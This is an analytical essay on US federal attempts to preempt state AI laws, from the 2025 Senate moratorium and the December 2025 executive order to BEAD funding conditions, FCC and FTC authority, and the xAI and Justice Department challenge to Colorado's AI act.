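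Most of the pending measures were unlikely to pass, and Brookman noted that the state laws were narrow and that a developer might not have to comply with any of them in practice. But the example is a good one, because a developer releases the same model in every state, and conflicting rules about how to build or test it would be a real burden. The argument is weaker for rules about how landlords and employers use AI. A landlord in Denver already has to follow Colorado's housing law, whatever New York requires. The company that sells the screening software does face several sets of rules, though a state could put most of the duties on the landlord.

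Frazier and Thierer also argued that states could go on protecting people through technology-neutral laws. They suggested that, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state might strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so it would probably have blocked the law they recommended. Less than two weeks earlier, Thierer had written that the moratorium would rightly limit new state rules on such systems. Venzke had good reason to call the moratorium "a confusing, unworkable morass" if two of its best-informed supporters could suggest a law that it probably forbade.

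Their historical examples don't support their case much either, because federal rules usually replaced the state ones, as the Brennan Center had noted. They cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and said that Congress had not replaced the state rules with new regulation, but the FCC went on regulating telephone companies.

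### The 99 to 1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate's language would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. She then reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the compromise did nothing to protect children or consumers. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported that she also warned of its effects on civil rights laws.

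The compromise collapsed on 30 June. That evening, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn, Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey submitted an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning. In his letter, Venzke had asked senators to support Amendment No. 2763, which he called the Cantwell-Markey amendment. The amendment that passed had the same purpose and was also sponsored by Cantwell and Markey, but it seems to have been filed separately.

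The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal failed, and Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year version days earlier. Venzke got the result he wanted, but the vote is poor evidence that senators agreed with him about civil rights.

### Later attempts in Congress

Republicans tried again within five months. In November 2025, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were seeking support for adding new preemption language to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. The final bill did not include it. The ACLU has since said that Congress "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption. That fairly describes the July vote, but Republican leaders dropped the defence bill proposal without a floor vote.

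The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was a more serious offer because it included federal duties. Roll Call reported that AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could be liable for up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

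The word "specifically" resolves Venzke's point about speed limits. A fair housing law doesn't specifically regulate AI development, so it would remain in force even without a rule of construction.

Venzke complained in May 2025 that the moratorium would lead to "an entirely unregulated AI ecosystem". That was an exaggeration even then, because federal law would still have applied, and it is plainly wrong about how the 2026 draft treats catastrophic risk. But the complaint still has merit on civil rights, because a biased hiring tool would fall far short of the draft's definition of a catastrophe. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Someone investigating a biased tool might well want that summary, and a plan for catastrophic risks would not replace it.

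Jina John, responding for the ACLU, said the federal government must not give technology companies "a blank check" to deploy AI without state oversight. Her criticism fits the 2025 moratorium better than the draft, which leaves laws on deployment alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, offered a more useful test when he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft might meet that test on catastrophic safety, but on discrimination by developers it would take away state powers without replacing them.

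The draft also supports Venzke's argument that state laws can be a foundation for federal ones. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their rules on transparency and audits. Had the moratorium passed in 2025, states could not have enforced such laws, and Congress would have had less to copy. So far Congress has borrowed only the states' safety rules, not anything like Colorado's duties on discrimination.

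On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) described it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Its sponsors say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

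In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the Obernolte-Trahan measure as preempting state laws on AI development for three years, and found that no AI bill had enough support to advance. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump opposed new federal restrictions on them. Without such restrictions, preemption would again remove state laws and put little in their place. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

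Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks had also stalled by the end of September. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

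## Can the White House restrict state AI laws without Congress?

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The Trump administration has therefore tried to use federal agencies' existing powers over grants, communications and consumer protection. This effort began with the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the Senate voted to remove the moratorium.

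In the plan, the administration asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, and other agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money, and to limit that money if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work under the Communications Act of 1934. Venzke argued in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (31 July 2025) that both measures might be unlawful. He acknowledged that the plan had no legal force of its own and that much would depend on how agencies carried it out.

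### Conditions on money a state already has

The Spending Clause lets Congress attach conditions to money it gives the states. Venzke relied on two limits to that power. A state must have clear notice of a condition when it receives the money, and the condition must relate to the money's purpose.

The notice rule comes mainly from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman*, a 1981 case about a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract. A state cannot knowingly accept terms it is unaware of or cannot work out, and the federal government cannot surprise it with new terms after it accepts. The Court repeated this in 2012, when it stopped the federal government from threatening to withhold states' existing Medicaid money to make them expand the program.

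The purpose rule comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold a small share of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, lost its challenge because the Court thought the drinking age was directly related to safe travel between states.

Suppose BEAD allotted a state $800 million in 2023. The state needs $500 million to build internet connections and plans to spend the other $300 million on related work, such as teaching people to use the internet. In 2025 it passes a law that makes employers test hiring software for discrimination. A year later the federal government withholds the $300 million because of that law.

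The state has a good argument that it lacked notice. Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws, so the state could not have known in 2023 that a hiring law would cost it money. The government could answer that an agency must still approve how the state spends the $300 million, so the condition applies to a future award. But the 2021 statute divides BEAD money among the states by formula, so the state could reply that the money was already part of its share.

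The state's argument about purpose also looks strong, since testing hiring software has no effect on whether a farmhouse gets an internet connection. But under *Dole*, a fairly loose relation to the purpose of the funding can be enough, and judges have rarely struck down a condition on this ground. The government could argue that people want fast connections partly to use AI, and that state rules will reduce the AI available to them.

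It also matters who wrote the condition. *Pennhurst* and *Dole* are about what Congress can demand, and in this example Congress demanded nothing. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump's first administration could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised it. Venzke's article focused on notice and purpose, but in his statement for the ACLU on the day of the plan he also objected that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress". That seems to be his best argument, because it would hold even if the condition were clear and closely related to broadband.

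His argument about notice wouldn't help a state that applies for a new grant. If the agency puts the AI condition in the application form, the state knows the terms before it accepts. The state would then have to argue that the condition is unrelated to the grant or that Congress never authorised it.

### How far the plan's wording could stretch

Some commentators thought the plan would have little effect. They pointed out that few federal funds are "AI-related", and that the plan affected a state's law only if the law might "hinder" the "effectiveness" of a particular award. The administration had also written that it should not interfere with prudent state laws.

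Venzke accepted that the plan used this wording but thought an agency could interpret all three terms broadly. "AI-related" money might include grants for school technology, rural broadband or local government cybersecurity. A law might "hinder" a program just by slowing it down, so the administration could object to civil rights reporting, privacy rules or zoning for data centres. He noted that the administration had already taken money from New York over immigration policy and from universities over student protests.

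The December 2025 executive order showed that he was right to worry. It restricted broadband money, one of his examples, and told agencies to review all their discretionary grants, not just those related to AI. But the administration did this by writing a broader instruction, not by stretching the plan's terms, so a narrower plan might not have protected the states either.

### The FCC and internet telephone calls

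Venzke thinks the FCC has almost no authority over AI. Congress has given the agency power over particular technologies, mainly telephone service, the radio spectrum and cable television. Software that scores job applicants is none of these, even if the applicants use it over the internet. Courts have also resisted the FCC's attempts to regulate newer technologies. In January 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's latest net neutrality rules, which would have barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites.

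The FCC could still try to rely on what courts have called a "federal policy of nonregulation". Under this argument, federal law deliberately leaves a service unregulated, so state regulation of it conflicts with federal law. Venzke acknowledged that some courts had accepted this argument for technologies such as internet telephone calls. His description fits two decisions by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, both about Minnesota.

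In *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007), the court upheld an FCC order that stopped the state from regulating Vonage, an internet calling company, as a telephone company. The FCC regulates calls between states and generally leaves calls within a state to that state. Vonage's customers could call from any broadband connection, so it was impractical to work out which calls stayed inside Minnesota. State rules for local calls would have governed interstate calls too.

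In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the same court decided that a cable company's internet calling was an "information service", a category Congress left largely unregulated in 1996. It ruled that Minnesota's regulation of it conflicted with that policy of nonregulation.

Venzke answers that these calls were "inseparable" from services the FCC can regulate. This argument explains the Vonage case well. It is also a good reason not to extend that case to AI, because Colorado can regulate hiring software without regulating anyone's interstate phone calls. The argument explains *Charter* less well, because that ruling depended on the label "information service". The statute defines that term to include a capability for generating or processing information over telecommunications, which fairly describes an online chatbot.

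But that description also fits most websites, and states regulate online businesses all the time. Other courts have been more sceptical of the theory. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC could not ban all state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority to impose such rules. When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Charter*, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation could preempt state law at all.

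Venzke is probably right about most state AI laws. The FCC would have a stronger case for preempting a state law on AI-generated voices in phone calls, because it already regulates those voices.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump turned the plan's ideas into instructions, most of them with deadlines. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these steps:

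- Lawsuits: within 30 days, the attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Possible grounds include interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.
- List of state laws: within 90 days, the Commerce Department must publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws. It must include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
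- Broadband money: also within 90 days, the department must announce that states with listed laws cannot receive BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has covered the cost of building connections. This applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
- Other grants: agencies must consider whether they can give discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce it while the grant lasts.
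- FCC: within 90 days of the list's publication, the chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Federal Trade Commission (FTC): within 90 days of the order, the chairman must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, and said it should not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or state rules on their own governments' use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still list it. ABC News reported that the White House had said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the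 order doesn't bind the agencies to that.

Venzke said the order was "not just dangerous, it's unconstitutional", according to Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation*. He argued that it retroactively changed the conditions on federal grants to states, which the Supreme Court does not allow. ZwillGen, a law firm, expected states to challenge the broadband condition under the Spending Clause. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not preempt state legislation.

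This was a stronger claim than Venzke had made in July, when he wrote that new conditions "may exceed" federal power. It is probably right about the broadband condition but goes too far as a description of the whole order, because the Constitution doesn't stop the attorney general from preparing lawsuits or the Commerce Department from publishing a list. The order also didn't take money from any state by itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argued more carefully that the president has no power to preempt state AI laws by executive order, and that this order would do less than its rhetoric suggested.

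### The administration's case

The administration can respond to its critics that, legally, it has not tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Trump's order did not declare any state law void. It told officials to use their existing powers and left a national standard to Congress. The federal government may also ask a court to strike down a state law it considers unconstitutional.

Trump gave three reasons for acting before Congress did. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. He also claimed that some make companies build ideological bias into their models. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, has given a good example of the first problem, though from online safety law rather than AI. He described laws that require companies to verify users' ages while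 restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The complaint about bias was aimed at Colorado. Trump wrote that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force companies to build models that give false answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. His adviser David Sacks made the same argument in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The argument has some merit, because software can produce unequal results from accurate data, as Moore's example of rebuilding money after Hurricane Katrina showed, and a company might change an accurate output to avoid liability. However, Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and the order omitted "unlawful"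 when it quoted the definition.

### What happened to the money

By December 2026 there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state because of an AI law. The Commerce Department was due to publish its list of onerous laws by 11 March but had not done so by 29 April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

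It missed the same deadline for the broadband notice. In June, Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, told a House subcommittee that she had made "no final decision" on linking the money to AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI, which is essentially Venzke's argument about statutory authority. Roth replied only that the agency would comply with the law.

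About $21 billion of BEAD's $42 billion was left after the first round of state plans, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The Senate had tied only $500 million to its moratorium. In September Roth's agency announced that it would use some of the remaining money for another round of construction and would deal with other uses later. At the end of the month the agency still had not issued guidance on those other uses, and six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed for it, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay affected states whether or not they had AI laws, so it put little pressure on any particular state to repeal one.

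California has had a similar dispute over regulations unrelated to AI. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in BEAD money because they feared that the conditions would preempt state rules, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state accepted the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve customers. If that dispute reaches a court, the ruling may show how much the federal government can demand in return for BEAD money.

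The FCC does not seem to have opened the proceeding that Trump ordered, and its deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list. The FTC acted late, voting on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced its law by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement is also only an agency's opinion of what the law means, and a court can disagree.

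### The lawsuit against Colorado

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 over the act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. The company alleged that the act forced developers to abandon objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

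The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by state governments. It reasoned that a company that must prevent even unintended disparities between groups has to consider race and sex when building a model. It also objected that the act exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. The intervention was apparently the first federal challenge to a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

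If the Justice Department had won on a broad version of its equal protection argument, the ruling might have reached beyond Colorado and endangered the disparate-impact rule in Title VII. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for a group of mostly white firefighters after New Haven threw out a promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. Colorado could have answered the Justice Department that checking whether a tool rejects more women does not treat any applicant differently because she is a woman.

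The Justice Department left out interstate commerce, as Cooper and colleagues noted, although Trump had named it first among the possible grounds for a challenge. Leaving it out was probably sensible, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states.

The judge did not decide any of these questions. xAI and the state agreed to put the company's request for an injunction on hold until Colorado had written rules under the act, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This is a substantial loss by Venzke's standards, because notice alone seldom reveals discrimination.

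The threat of an injunction probably made a weaker law easier to pass, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

No court has ruled on Venzke's arguments about AI conditions on grants or the FCC's authority over AI. The Colorado case would not have tested them, because a judge could have struck down Colorado's act under the First Amendment or the Equal Protection Clause without considering whether a federal agency can withhold broadband money or preempt state AI laws.

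The White House has also opposed state bills directly. It called a Utah bill "unfixable", though the sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican. The bill would have required AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it next session, Keith reported.
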